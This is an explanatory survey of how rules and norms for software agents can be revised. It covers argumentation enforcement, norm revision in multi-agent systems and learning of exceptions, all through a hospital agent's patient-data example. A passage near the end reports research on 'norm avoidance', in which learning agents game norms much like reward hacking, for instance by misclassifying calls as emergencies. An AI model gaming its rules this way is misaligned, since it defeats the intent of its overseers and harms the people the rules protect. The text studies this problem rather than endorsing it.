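Publishers of legislation need to record these dates even if they do no formal reasoning with them. Governatori and colleagues observe that a retroactive amendment forks the chain of versions. One branch keeps the original history, and the other shows the history as amended. Akoma Ntoso, a standard from the OASIS consortium for marking up legal documents, represents an act as one work with many dated versions. Its metadata can list events such as enactment, amendment and repeal, and can attach periods of force and of efficacy to individual provisions. These tags let a reader retrieve the text for a given date, but they do not determine whether a tenant keeps a house after a repeal.

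An agent's audit log needs similar information, because an entry that reads only "request refused, day 5" doesn't let an auditor tell whether the agent broke the rules or the hospital later changed them. For each decision, the log should record the time, the facts available to the agent, the version of the rule base and the rules that produced the result. For each patch, it should record the day of adoption, the day from which the patch counts, who approved it and whether earlier effects stand. Facts also need two dates. If staff learn on day 8 that the day-5 call was genuine, the log should show that the emergency existed on day 5 and that the agent had no record of it until day 8.

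The log should also link each decision to the later decisions that relied on it, as the watch-list entry relied on the refusal. Without those links, staff would have to search by hand for the indirect effects of an annulment. An agent that keeps only its current rules and recomputes old decisions from them treats every deletion as an annulment, while one that never reopens a stored decision treats every deletion as an abrogation. Either default may be reasonable, but the hospital should choose one before anyone deletes a rule.

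## Treating an exception as a new argument: revision and enforcement of argumentation frameworks

The methods described so far edit a list of rules or the dates attached to them. Argumentation theory instead works with the reasons the rules supply in a particular case. Applying the hospital's code to the ambulance request produces a set of arguments, some of which attack others. The theory treats an exception as a new argument or attack that changes which arguments are accepted.

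### The hospital case as a graph

Phan Minh Dung introduced the standard model, the *argumentation framework*, in 1995. It is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is a set of attacks, each from one argument to another. It can be drawn as a graph with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. The model uses only the attacks, not the content of the arguments.

On day 5 the hospital's graph has a single argument, and the patch and a later worry about false callers add two more:

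- **Ban**: the allergy list is patient data, so staff must not send it.
- **Emergency**: there is an emergency, so staff may send the list. This attacks Ban.
- **Unverified**: nobody has confirmed who the caller is, so the emergency exception does not apply. This attacks Emergency.

The graph is then Unverified → Emergency → Ban. Dung called a set of arguments that one can accept together an *extension* and defined several kinds, of which the *grounded extension* is the most cautious. To find it, one accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. On day 5 this yields Ban. Once Emergency is added, it is accepted and Ban is rejected. Once Unverified is added as well, Emergency is rejected and Ban is accepted again, as in defeasible logic when an exception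 had its own exception.

A *stable extension* is a set whose members do not attack one another and which attacks every argument outside it. In the three-argument graph, the only stable extension is {Unverified, Ban}, the same as the grounded one. The two can differ when arguments attack each other. Suppose the graph contained only Ban and Emergency, and the staff had not decided whether Emergency outranks Ban, so that each attacks the other. The grounded extension would be empty, but there would be two stable extensions, {Ban} and {Emergency}. Someone therefore has to decide which rule has priority before drawing a one-way arrow between them.

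Adding a single argument that attacks itself, and that no other argument attacks, leaves a graph with no stable extension. This removes even the verdicts on unrelated matters, such as a hospital's verdicts about parking. The grounded extension does not have this problem, which is a good reason for an agent to use it.

In *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex (2010) studied how adding one argument changes a framework's extensions. In general, accepted arguments can become rejected, rejected ones can become accepted, and the number of extensions can rise or fall, so an editor who adds an exception has to recompute them.

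### Choosing the result and finding the edit

Ringo Baumann and Gerhard Brewka turned the question around in 2010. Given a set of arguments that ought to stand, how can one change the graph so that it does? They called this *enforcement*. Baumann, Doutre and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcement in Formal Argumentation*, classify its variants by the edits that they allow:

- An *expansion* adds arguments and attacks and deletes nothing. It is *normal* if every new attack involves a new argument.
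- A *strong* expansion is a normal one in which no old argument attacks a new one. A statute that overrides everything before it works this way.
- A *weak* expansion is a normal one in which no new argument attacks an old one. A ward's local rule that may not contradict hospital policy would be an example.
- A *local update* keeps the arguments fixed and adds or deletes attacks between them.

*Strict* enforcement requires the chosen set itself to be an extension, while *non-strict* enforcement requires only that some extension contain it.

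Suppose the hospital wants Emergency to stand in the graph Unverified → Emergency → Ban. The usual measure of effort is the number of attacks added or deleted. Adding an argument costs nothing in itself, because an argument without attacks has no effect on any conflict. Under the grounded definition, the cheapest edits are these:

| Allowed edits | Goal | Cheapest edit | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
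| Strong expansion | Emergency stands | Add Callback ("staff rang the ambulance service back on its listed number"), which attacks Unverified | 1 |
| Weak expansion | Emergency stands | None exists | impossible |
| Local update | Emergency stands | Delete the attack from Unverified | 1 |
| Local update | Only Emergency stands | Delete that attack and add one from Emergency to Unverified | 2 |
| Normal expansion | Only Emergency stands | None exists | impossible |

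The fourth row needs more than one change. A non-empty grounded extension always contains an argument that nothing attacks, so if Emergency is to be the only member, the attack on it must be removed. Unverified then has no attacker and is also in the extension, unless another attack defeats it. In the last row, only a new argument could defeat Unverified, and that argument would then have to be in the extension with Emergency.

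Under the stable definition, the fourth row needs only one change. Adding an attack from Emergency to Unverified makes {Emergency} a stable extension, and enforcement in this sense requires only one suitable extension. But {Unverified, Ban} remains a stable extension too, so the agent has two opposite answers. An agent that must act on a single verdict needs every extension to contain the chosen argument.

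### When enforcement is possible and what it costs

Baumann and Brewka's main positive result is that a strong expansion can enforce any set whose members do not attack one another, provided the goal is non-strict. The proof adds one argument that attacks every argument outside the set. Legislators do much the same when they write "notwithstanding any other provision of this code". No expansion can enforce a set whose members attack one another, because expansions never delete an attack. Strict enforcement by normal expansion also fails for any set that does not already defend itself against all its attackers, as in the last row of the table.

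The construction in the proof is crude, since in a graph of 500 arguments it would add nearly 500 attacks to release one allergy list. Baumann, in *What Does it Take to Enforce an Argument?* (2012), asked for the smallest number instead. For non-strict enforcement with arbitrary edits, and for several definitions of extension, though not the grounded one, the answer is

min { attacks inside C′ + unanswered attackers of C′ },

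where C′ ranges over all sets containing the chosen set C, and an unanswered attacker is an argument outside C′ that attacks C′ without being attacked by it. For C = {Emergency}, taking C′ = {Emergency} gives 0 + 1, because Unverified is unanswered. Taking C′ = {Emergency, Unverified} gives 1 + 0, because the only attack is now inside the set. Including Ban raises the total to 2. The two choices that cost 1 correspond to the two edits in the table, answering Unverified with a new argument and deleting its attack.

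If the editor may not delete attacks, C′ must be free of internal conflict and only the second term counts. Baumann found that the minimum is then the same whether the editor may add only strong arguments or also new attacks between old ones. With weak expansions, the minimum under most definitions is zero if the set already belongs to an extension and infinite otherwise.

The smallest edit that makes an argument acceptable again is sometimes not an attack on its direct attackers. Suppose two objections block the sending of the list, a dispatcher's confirmation would answer both, and a report that the dispatcher's log is faulty defeats the confirmation. Answering the objections separately takes two new attacks, but refuting the report takes only one, because the confirmation then defeats both objections.

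However, counting changed attacks is a poor way to choose a policy. Adding Callback releases the list to callers whom staff have rung back, while deleting the attack from Unverified releases it to anyone who claims an emergency, yet each edit changes one attack. A hospital would want to weight attacks by importance, or protect some from deletion, before letting a program choose between such edits.

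Baumann also showed that two graphs that currently give the same verdicts can differ in how much effort a later change takes. In one pair of three-argument graphs, the same single argument stands in both, but making another one stand takes one added attack in the first and two in the second. Similarly, the two hospitals' rule lists gave identical answers until both dropped rule 1.

### Computing the smallest edit

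One can try every edit in a graph of three arguments, but the search is hard in larger graphs because any ordered pair of arguments is a possible attack. A graph of 250 arguments has 62,500 candidates. In *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Extension Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation*, Wallner, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2017) worked out how hard this search is when the arguments are fixed and only attacks may change. A *preferred* extension is a largest set of arguments that has no internal conflict and defends all its members.

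| Definition of extension | Strict | Non-strict |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | fast | NP-complete |
| Grounded | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Preferred | harder than NP-complete, on standard assumptions | NP-complete |

Strict enforcement is easy for stable extensions because the target set is known in advance. The program deletes every attack within the set and adds one attack from the set to each outside argument it does not yet attack. Each of these changes is necessary, so the total is minimal. In the non-strict case, the program must also find the larger set that will contain the target set.

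The result for grounded extensions is more surprising, because the grounded extension of a fixed graph is easy to compute. But one change in a distant part of the graph can overturn a chain of arguments and get the chosen one accepted, as with the faulty log, and the program has to find where to make that change. In the strict case, an edit that gets the chosen set accepted may also get other arguments accepted that should be rejected.

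Solvers can still handle problems of moderate size. In *Pakota*, Niskanen, Wallner and Järvisalo (2016) describe a program they released for the computationally hard variants. It uses *maximum satisfiability*, which finds a solution that meets every hard constraint and breaks as few soft ones as possible. The hard constraints require the chosen arguments to stand, and each possible attack has a soft constraint that it remain present or absent as before.

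Niskanen, Wallner and Järvisalo (2018), in *Extension Enforcement under Grounded Semantics in Abstract Argumentation*, extended the approach to grounded extensions and tested three methods. They took graphs of up to 300 arguments from a 2017 solver competition and computed the grounded extension of each. They then removed each member and added each non-member with a probability of 5 per cent, and looked for the smallest edit that would enforce the resulting set. This gave 1,340 test problems, each with a 900-second limit.

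Non-strict problems were harder than strict ones. On the non-strict problems, an encoding in answer set programming, a general language for logical search problems, solved only graphs with fewer than 50 arguments, and the direct maximum satisfiability encoding solved only graphs with fewer than 150. A third method solved some graphs with 250 arguments. It repeatedly enforces an easier condition and checks whether the result also meets the grounded condition. If not, it excludes that result and others that would fail for the same reason. This method was often the fastest on the problems it solved, but the best direct encoding solved more problems overall.

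These problems are artificial and were run on 2017 solvers, so they indicate the scale of the difficulty better than they predict run times today. They suggest that a program could search overnight for a patch to a graph of a few hundred arguments, but could not rely on finding one while an ambulance crew waits.

### Keeping the other verdicts in place

Enforcement protects only the chosen set, and everything else may change. AGM-style revision of frameworks also requires the other verdicts to change as little as possible. In 2014, Sylvie Coste-Marquis and colleagues proposed a method that first finds the collections of accepted sets that meet the new requirement and stay closest to the old ones, then looks for graphs that produce them. Sometimes no single graph does, and the method returns several. For example, {Ban} and {Ban, Unverified} cannot both be stable extensions of one graph. A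 stable extension attacks everything outside it, so if {Ban} were stable, Ban would attack Unverified and the two could not belong to the same extension. In 2015, Martin Diller and colleagues defined revision operators that always return one graph, and characterised them by postulates. Baumann and Brewka later studied the counterpart of contraction, which involves finding the closest graph that lacks certain extensions.

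*Status enforcement*, a more direct safeguard, lets the editor name one set of arguments that must stand and another that must not. The program then looks for the smallest change that achieves both. For the hospital, Emergency might go in the first set and an argument for releasing the whole archive in the second. Baumann and colleagues report that this problem is NP-complete for grounded extensions, so its complexity class is no harder than that of ordinary enforcement.

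This approach still doesn't fully cover regressions, because the graph contains the arguments that arise from one request, and an advertiser's request with no emergency produces a different graph. Checking that a patch preserves earlier decisions requires rebuilding the graph for each recorded case and recomputing its extension, which is quick under grounded semantics.

An editor may also not know which objections will come up. *Control argumentation frameworks*, which Yannis Dimopoulos, Jean-Guy Mailly and Pavlos Moraitis introduced in 2018, divide a graph into fixed arguments, uncertain ones, and ones the agent may choose to use. The agent tries to choose arguments that make its target stand however the uncertain part turns out. The hospital could use such a graph to test whether Callback would be enough if a caller's identity, the dispatcher's log or both came into question.

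The same researchers applied these frameworks to automated negotiation, where one agent selects arguments to persuade another whose views it only partly knows. In their experiments, the selected arguments raised the rate of agreement even when much of the opponent's graph was uncertain. The survey by Baumann and colleagues also mentions an access-control application, similar to the hospital's problem, but describes no use of enforcement to amend a statute. It discusses law mainly by comparing a change in the definition of extension to a move between criminal and civil standards of proof.

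### A graph edit may match no rule edit

The hospital can change the argumentation graph only by changing its rules, because the rules determine the graph. Research on abstract frameworks assumes that a new argument may attack any existing one, but the rules may not allow that attack.

Rapberger and Ulbricht (2023), in *On Dynamics in Structured Argumentation Formalisms*, show that the graph alone is not enough to determine whether a repair is available. They use *assumption-based argumentation*, in which arguments derive conclusions from assumptions using rules. Each assumption has a *contrary*, and an argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption the other relies on.

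Their example carries over to two hospitals. Both assume that the emergency exception is available and that the caller is unverified, and both have the rule that staff may send the list if the exception is available. They differ in one further rule:

- Hospital A: the exception is unavailable if the caller is unverified.
- Hospital B: the exception is unavailable.

Each hospital's rules produce four arguments, one for each of the two assumptions, one for sending the list, and one against the exception. The argument against the exception attacks both the assumption that the exception is available and the argument for sending the list. The two hospitals' graphs are identical, and in both the list is not sent.

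In the graph, one new argument attacking the argument against the exception would release the list in either hospital. Hospital A can produce such an argument by adding a rule that establishes that the caller is verified. Hospital B cannot, because its argument against the exception relies on no assumption and so cannot be attacked. It would have to delete or rewrite its rule. Even in Hospital A, the new rule creates two attacks instead of the one required in the graph, because it attacks both the assumption that the caller is unverified and the argument that relies on it.

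The rules also make the problem harder to compute. In an abstract graph, checking whether normal expansion can make a set accepted only requires checking that the set has no internal conflict, but Rapberger and Ulbricht proved that deciding whether added rules can make a conclusion accepted is NP-hard. The number of arguments can also grow exponentially with the length of the rule base, so a method that is fast on graphs may be slow on the rules behind them.

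Their version of the problem forbids adding a rule that directly concludes the desired result, since this would make enforcement trivial. The restriction suits a litigant, who must win using the existing code plus new facts and side rules. The hospital's managers have the authority to write rule 3, so the hard part for them is making sure nothing defeats it.

### Keeping more of the rules in the graph

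One reply to the objection is to restrict the edits. Baumann and colleagues describe cases in which one argument is part of another. The hospital's argument that an allergy list is patient data is part of both Ban and an argument that staff must encrypt the list. An exception that attacks the classification must therefore attack both larger arguments, and a program that edits only the arrow to Ban would propose a patch that no rule could produce. Wallner proposes structural constraints that rule out such edits, for example by requiring that whatever attacks a part also attacks the whole. *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) separates the point where a conflict originates from the arguments that depend on it, as rule-based and assumption-based systems naturally do. With that information, the staff could see that an objection to the classification also affects the duty to encrypt,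 whereas Emergency attacks only the conclusion that staff must not send the list.

Rapberger and Ulbricht instead attach two labels to each argument: its conclusion and its *vulnerabilities*, meaning the conclusions that would defeat it. Hospital A's argument against the exception has the vulnerability "the caller is verified", and Hospital B's has none. The graphs now differ, so a program can tell from them which hospital a new rule can help. Deciding enforcement on these labelled graphs is fast again. It is also fast for rule bases in a restricted form, which generate only about as many arguments as they have rules and assumptions. They show that this form is as expressive as the general one, but a hospital would have to translate its rules into the restricted form and keep them in it.

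In work on defeasible logic programming published in 2013, Moguillansky and colleagues revise the program of rules directly. Their method adds the rules for a new argument, traces the attacks and counterattacks that would defeat it, and removes rules from the program until the argument stands. Every result is a rule base that someone could adopt. The choice of which rules to remove depends on the criterion of minimal change, and they discuss several. An editor therefore faces the same decision as in contraction, except that the method only has to consider rules that take part in defeating the new argument.

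## Revising norms while a multi-agent system runs

Hospital staff can judge a single refusal wrong, but a multi-agent system may produce far more decisions than anyone can read. Researchers on such systems therefore treat norms as a means to the system owner's aim, and say a program should change them when the records show that they no longer serve it. For example, if traffic stays jammed while every driver obeys the speed limit, the limit needs changing, even though it conflicts with no other rule and nobody has complained about a particular decision.

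Davide Dell'Anna, Mehdi Dastani and Fabiano Dalpiaz of Utrecht University set out this approach in 2018 and developed it over the next four years with Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and others. Most of their examples come from road traffic.

### What a runtime supervisor contains

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, sketch a supervisor, a program that watches the agents from outside while the system runs. It works with four things:

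- *Traces* are records of what the agents did. A car's trace might list its position and top speed in each kilometre of a motorway.
- *Objectives* are what the owner wants from the system as a whole, such as short journeys or few collisions.
- *Enforced norms* apply to the agents, and the supervisor detects violations and imposes *sanctions*, such as fines.
- A *revision step* compares the traces with the objectives and replaces norms that fail to serve them.

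The owner cannot simply enact the objectives as norms. A driver can stay below 100 km/h, but avoiding a collision also depends on other drivers and the weather.

A designer can make violations impossible instead of fining them, for example by closing a road. This is called *regimentation*. The hospital's agent is regimented because its software never sends what rule 2 forbids. A nurse with access to the records can still break rule 2 and be held accountable afterwards.

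### Relaxing and strengthening a norm

The 2018 paper compares norms by the behaviour they rule out. A *path* is one possible course of events in the system, and each set of norms has a set of paths that violate at least one norm. *Relaxing* the norms removes paths from that set without adding any, and *strengthening* them does the reverse. Any other change is an *alteration*.

The norms in this work have a condition that triggers them, a state that they prohibit or require, and a deadline at which they lapse. Nick Tinnemeier, Dastani and others had used this form in agent programming in 2009. Written this way, rule 2 takes effect when someone requests patient data, prohibits sending it outside, and lapses when staff close the request. An editor can relax it through any of its three parts:

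| Part | Change that relaxes a prohibition | Example for rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Make it harder to meet | Apply the ban only to requests that staff have marked as routine |
| Prohibited state | Make it narrower | Ban sending only to recipients other than ambulance services |
| Deadline | Make it easier to reach | End the ban once staff confirm an emergency |

Narrowing rule 2 and overriding it with rule 3 are the same relaxation by this measure, because both newly allow exactly the paths on which an allergy list leaves the hospital in an emergency. Dropping rule 2 is a much larger relaxation. A patch that also required staff to notify the ward after sending a list would be an alteration, because it would newly allow some paths and forbid others.

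The distinction helps the hospital choose which cases to rerun when checking for regressions. A relaxation cannot make a lawful act unlawful, so the hospital only has to rerun the cases in which the agent rightly refused. After a strengthening, it would rerun the cases in which the agent rightly acted, and after an alteration, it would rerun both.

### Adjusting the fine

A supervisor can also keep the norm and change the sanction, which affects how often agents break the norm. Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, tested this on a simulated two-lane ring road with a speed limit. The city's objectives were short trips and few halted cars. The supervisor knew that cautious drivers never wanted to speed and that the other three types would pay fines of up to 0, 1 or 2 units to do so.

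The supervisor learned from the traces how likely the objectives were to hold when cars obeyed the limit and when they broke it. If v is the probability of a violation, then

P(objectives) = P(objectives | obeyed) × (1 − v) + P(objectives | violated) × v.

If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, and v is 0.5, the objectives hold with probability 0.7. To raise this to 0.8, v has to fall to 0.25. If the four types of driver are equally common, up to half of drivers are willing to speed when the fine is 1, and up to a quarter when it is 2, so the supervisor should raise the fine to 2.

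A strategy called *sensitivity* relies on this calculation. A simpler strategy, *synergy*, learns only whether violations help or hurt and moves to the nearest untried fine in the right direction. If the target were 0.9, sensitivity would set the fine to 3 immediately, while synergy would try 2 first.

The experiment had four contexts, combining 40 or 100 cars with the presence or absence of an obstacle. Each context had its own fine from 0 to 3, which gives 256 settings. Dell'Anna and his co-authors made six scenarios from two speed limits and three mixes of drivers, and started each strategy from every setting. They compared the two strategies with three searches that tried nearby settings without using what the supervisor had learned.

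| Search | Average steps to a good setting, all scenarios | Scenario with only 10 good settings |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, any setting within 8 units of fine | 209.44 | 236.44 |
| Blind, 20 nearest settings | 36.25 | 41.14 |
| Blind, 10 nearest settings | 31.48 | 28.94 |
| Synergy | 14.73 | 50.00 |
| Sensitivity | 4.98 | 14.13 |

The paper's summary compares an average of 9.85 steps for its two strategies with 92.39 for the blind ones, but most of that gap comes from the worst blind search. Sensitivity is about six times faster than the best blind search, which is itself a weak baseline. In a scenario where 65 of 256 settings are good, drawing settings at random without repeats would find a good one in about four draws on average, while sensitivity took 6.02 steps. This comparison is rough because the step counts include backtracking. Sensitivity's advantage is clearest when good settings are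 rare. With 10 good settings, random drawing would need about 23 draws.

In that scenario, three-quarters of the drivers were cautious and the limit was very low. With few cars and an obstacle on the road, meeting the objectives required a violation rate of 9 to 17 per cent. The best fine was therefore low enough that some drivers would pay it.

That may be acceptable for speeding, but with a fine, who breaks the rule depends on who is willing to pay. If the hospital lowered the penalty for sending patient data outside, it would encourage whoever minded the penalty least, whether they were helping an ambulance crew or an advertiser. A fine that fell to zero only in emergencies would work as an exception, but someone would first have to add emergencies to the contexts that the supervisor distinguishes.

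### Rewriting the norm from labelled traces

The designer of an open system, which agents can join and leave freely, rarely knows the agents' preferences. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) present DDNR, a method that does not require this knowledge. It revises the wording of a norm instead of the fine for violating it, and needs only traces that a person or program has labelled good or bad. A norm fits the traces well if the bad ones violate it and the good ones do not.

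DDNR first generates candidate revisions by combining the old norm with facts from the traces. To relax a prohibition, it uses facts from traces that violate the prohibition to narrow the condition or the prohibited state, or to add ways of reaching the deadline. To strengthen a prohibition, it uses facts from traces that comply with it. It then selects the candidate with the highest *accuracy*, the share of traces that the norm classifies correctly.

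The test simulated a 10-kilometre motorway with cars and trucks, three-quarters of which always obeyed the norms on maximum speed and minimum distance. A trace counted as good if the vehicle's CO2 emissions never reached 100 grams per second and the trip took less than 450 seconds. DDNR received the labels but not these criteria. Dell'Anna and colleagues report that the revised norms separated good from bad traces significantly more accurately than the original ones.

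In the hospital example, the agent obeyed rule 2 on day 5 and the outcome was bad. When a trace obeys a norm but is labelled bad, DDNR treats the behaviour as something the norm should have prohibited, so it would try to strengthen rule 2. It might extend the prohibition to refusing requests in an emergency, and then the agent could neither send the list nor refuse to send it.

To learn the exception, DDNR needs a trace in which somebody broke the rule and the result was good. Suppose a nurse received such a request, confirmed the emergency, and sent the allergy list in spite of the ban. From the facts recorded between the request and the sending, DDNR could add "an allergy list in a confirmed emergency" to the events that end the ban, which gives the staff's exception. A regimented agent never produces such a trace, so its own logs contain no evidence for relaxing its rules.

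The exception has to go into the deadline because DDNR builds formulas only with "and" and "or". It cannot add "no emergency" to the condition unless the records mark routine requests with a separate fact.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, so turning away one ambulance crew lowers it no more than turning away one routine caller. Dell'Anna and colleagues chose accuracy for data with equal numbers of good and bad traces, and they note that a designer can substitute a measure that reflects how serious each kind of error is.

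Whether revising several norms improves the set depends on how correctly classified traces are counted. The 2022 paper warns that improving each norm separately can make the set worse. In its example of four traces, the revision improves one norm and leaves the other no worse, yet the number of traces that both classify correctly falls from one to none. But this count requires a bad trace to violate every norm. In a rule base, it is enough for a bad act to break one rule, so an improper disclosure doesn't have to break the encryption rule too. If a bad trace has to violate at least one norm and a good trace none, the same revision raises the number of correctly classified traces from one to two.

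### How hard it is to find the right norm

DDNR computes an approximate answer because an exact one can be hard to find. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* that deciding whether any conditional norm separates the good traces in a given set from the bad ones is NP-complete. The proof uses a reduction from 3-SAT, like the one for finding priorities in defeasible logic.

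The translation uses one state s to trigger the norm and another state t that the norm prohibits. Each variable in the formula has two more states, one for "true" and one for "false". The traces force the norm's deadline to include exactly one of each pair. Each clause also has a good trace that starts at s, passes through the states for the clause's three alternatives, and ends at t. Reaching t would violate the norm unless the deadline came first, so the deadline must include at least one of those three states. A norm that classifies all the traces correctly therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

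Minimal revision, the problem of deciding whether some norm within a given editing distance of the old one separates the traces, is also NP-complete. It is at least as hard as the original problem because the two are the same when the permitted distance is large enough to reach every possible norm.

These results describe how the worst cases grow, and a small rule base may never produce them. A program could try all of the roughly 16.8 million prohibitions possible with three recorded facts, but with four facts there are about 280 trillion. A hospital looking for an exception need not consider every prohibition, though. If its log has 20 facts and an exception may combine up to three of them, there are only 1,350 candidates, and each can be checked against the log quickly. DDNR limits its search in a similar way, at the risk of missing a better norm.

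A small rule base is more likely to run into traces that no norm can separate. The 2021 paper gives a good trace (s₁, s₂, s₃) and a bad trace (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃). The shorter trace violates every conditional norm that the longer one violates, because the repeated state adds no new sequence of trigger and prohibited act. The hospital would have this problem if it wanted to answer a caller's first request for a list but block an identical second one.

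### Norms that change by a rule written in advance

A system can handle the second request if its norms depend on what has already happened. In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) give a system several *normative states*, which work like modes. Each mode forbids certain actions in certain situations, and a fixed rule determines the next mode from the current mode and the situation. The hospital could have one mode before a caller's first request and another after it.

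In the main example, a producer makes one item at a time and two consumers keep asking for it. A fixed norm that forbids serving one consumer when both ask can shut that consumer out forever. With no norm, the producer may serve the same one every time. A norm that changes mode after each round and requires the producer to serve the consumers in turn ensures that both get the item.

The added flexibility makes norms harder to design. Finding fixed norms that achieve a stated objective is NP-complete, while finding norms with modes is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Agents that join later must also work out which mode is in force, and Huang and colleagues study when they can do so. In their model, agents cannot break the norms.

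A mode change takes effect without anyone writing a patch, so a hospital that had foreseen ambulance requests would not have refused one on day 5. Mode changes do not help with exceptions that nobody foresaw.

### Creating norms from conflicts and requests

Other systems create new norms as problems occur, an approach called *online norm synthesis*. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) reviews earlier systems of this kind. Most use a central program to detect conflicts, such as collisions, and some prohibit the action an agent took just before the conflict.

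Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, also test whether agents would keep following the new norms. When two cars collide at a junction, their system creates four norms: always go, give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way. It assigns each norm to a quarter of the cars, measures how well they do, and increases the share of cars using norms that do better than average. In their example, a car gets 1 for going while the other stops, 0.7 for stopping, and 0 if both go. If every car gives way to the right, a car averages 0.85, because it goes half the time and stops half the time. A lone car that always went would average 0.5, and one that always stopped would average 0.7, so no car gains by switching. In a traffic simulation, the system produced stable sets of norms that avoided collisions.

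This works for coordination because a collision harms the drivers themselves. Privacy rules, however, protect someone outside the exchange. An agent that sends records and an advertiser that receives them may both gain, so a process that spreads whatever benefits the participants would tend to eliminate rule 2.

Morris-Martin and colleagues propose letting the agents request changes to norms, and they expect participating agents to notice problems with a norm well before an outside observer would. An agent that sees a bad result from obeying a norm sends a request to a *synthesizer* agent. The request gives the context and the reason and, if the agent can suggest one, a new norm. The synthesizers draft a norm and vote on it, and an "Oracle" gives final approval.

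This would fill the gap in the hospital's evidence. The agent could refuse the ambulance crew on day 5 and report the refusal as a likely mistake the same day, so it would not have to break a rule to show that an exception was needed. Their position paper has no experiments, so it does not show how many requests would be sound and how many would serve the agent's own goals.

### When agents adapt, and what the labels leave out

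A revised norm can change the behaviour that justified it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that learn by trial and error under norms, describes one such response, called *norm avoidance*. The agent games the norms, much as a learning agent may exploit a flaw in its reward, and behaves in ways its designer did not intend. The thesis proposes ways to reduce this and tests cases in which the agent itself brings about the circumstances that defeat a norm. Every exception gives an agent an opportunity to do this. For example, if the hospital's agent gains from completing requests and can classify a call as an emergency, it may learn to classify more calls as emergencies.

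The traffic experiments do not test for this. The ring-road drivers had fixed preferences that the supervisor knew, and a set share of the motorway vehicles ignored the norms regardless of their content. DDNR also scores a new norm on traces that agents produced under the old one, so a high score does not show how they will act after the change. A supervisor could collect more traces and revise again, but the agents may have adapted again by then. None of these experiments used agents built on language models, which can read a norm's text and look for ways around it.

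A supervisor may also measure an objective correctly and still miss why a case was exceptional. The motorway traces recorded position, speed, distance and whether the vehicle was a car or a truck. An unmarked police car racing to an accident and a commuter late for work could leave identical traces, and no revised norm could then permit one and forbid the other. Labelling the police car's trip as good would not help, because the label doesn't include the reason. Someone who knows the reason has to add it to the records before a program can write the exception.

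## Learning exceptions from counterexample cases

By day 8 the hospital's staff knew that refusing the ambulance crew was wrong, but they did not yet have an exception to adopt. A sixth view of rule change holds that this is the usual situation, because people recognise a bad decision more reliably than they write the rule that would have prevented it. On this view, people should judge cases and let a program find an exception that fits their judgments. DDNR already works this way, revising norms from labelled traces, but unlike *inductive logic programming*, it cannot write "unless" into a norm.

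### How a program learns an "unless"

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define the field as a form of machine learning that induces a set of logical rules from training examples. Most machine learning keeps its data in tables. Here the data are logic programs too, so a learner can start from the rules that a hospital already has. A learning problem has four parts:

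- *Background rules*, B, which the learner takes as given.
- *Positive examples*, which should follow from the finished program.
- *Negative examples*, which should not follow from it.
- A *hypothesis space*, the set of rules that the learner may consider.

The learner looks for a *hypothesis* H, a set of rules from that space, such that B and H together imply every positive example and no negative one. If several hypotheses succeed, it usually chooses the shortest.

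In the simplest logic programs, this method cannot add an exception to an existing rule, because a new rule can only add conclusions, not withdraw a refusal. The learner needs *negation as failure*, in which "not X" holds whenever the program cannot prove X. The hospital would first rewrite rule 2 as "refuse if the item is patient data and not an exception". Until a rule establishes an exception, the program refuses every request for patient data, as it did on day 1. The learner then has to write rules that define the exceptions.

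Dimopoulos and Kakas (1995), in *Learning Non-Monotonic Logic Programs*, study how to learn exceptions in programs whose conclusions may no longer hold when new rules are added. The system in *Learning Extended Logic Programs* learns general rules from positive examples, uses negative examples to identify exceptions, and generalises those exceptions into rules that cancel the general ones. Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, apply the idea recursively. Their learner finds a pattern in the exceptions and can then look for exceptions to that pattern, much as the hospital's emergency exception later needed its own exception for unverified callers.

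*The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) describes a widely used learner of this kind. An *answer set* is a consistent set of conclusions that a program supports, and a program can have several. ILASP accepts a positive example if at least one answer set agrees with it, and a negative example only if no answer set does. If the staff entered "send the list to the ambulance crew" as a positive example, the learned rules could still have another answer set in which the agent refuses. Entering the refusal as a negative example rules out that answer set.

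### Five requests and two rules

Suppose the staff label five requests for patient data:

| Request | Item | Emergency | Caller | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allergy list | yes | ambulance crew | send |
| 2 | Allergy list | no | advertiser | refuse |
| 3 | Psychiatric notes | yes | ambulance crew | refuse |
| 4 | X-ray | no | insurer | refuse |
| 5 | Allergy list | yes | ambulance crew | send |

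The learner may use three conditions: the item is an allergy list, there is an emergency, and the caller is an ambulance crew. No single condition is enough. "Allergy list" alone would release the list in request 2, and "emergency" or "ambulance crew" alone would release the notes in request 3. Two pairs of conditions fit all five requests:

- **Emergency version:** an allergy list in an emergency is an exception.
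- **Ambulance version:** an allergy list for an ambulance crew is an exception.

The emergency and ambulance versions of the rule are equally long, so a preference for short rules does not decide between them. The sixth request comes from a casualty ward in another city, which needs an allergy list in an emergency. Only the emergency version allows the list to be sent. If an ambulance crew asks for a list a week later to complete its paperwork, only the ambulance version allows it.

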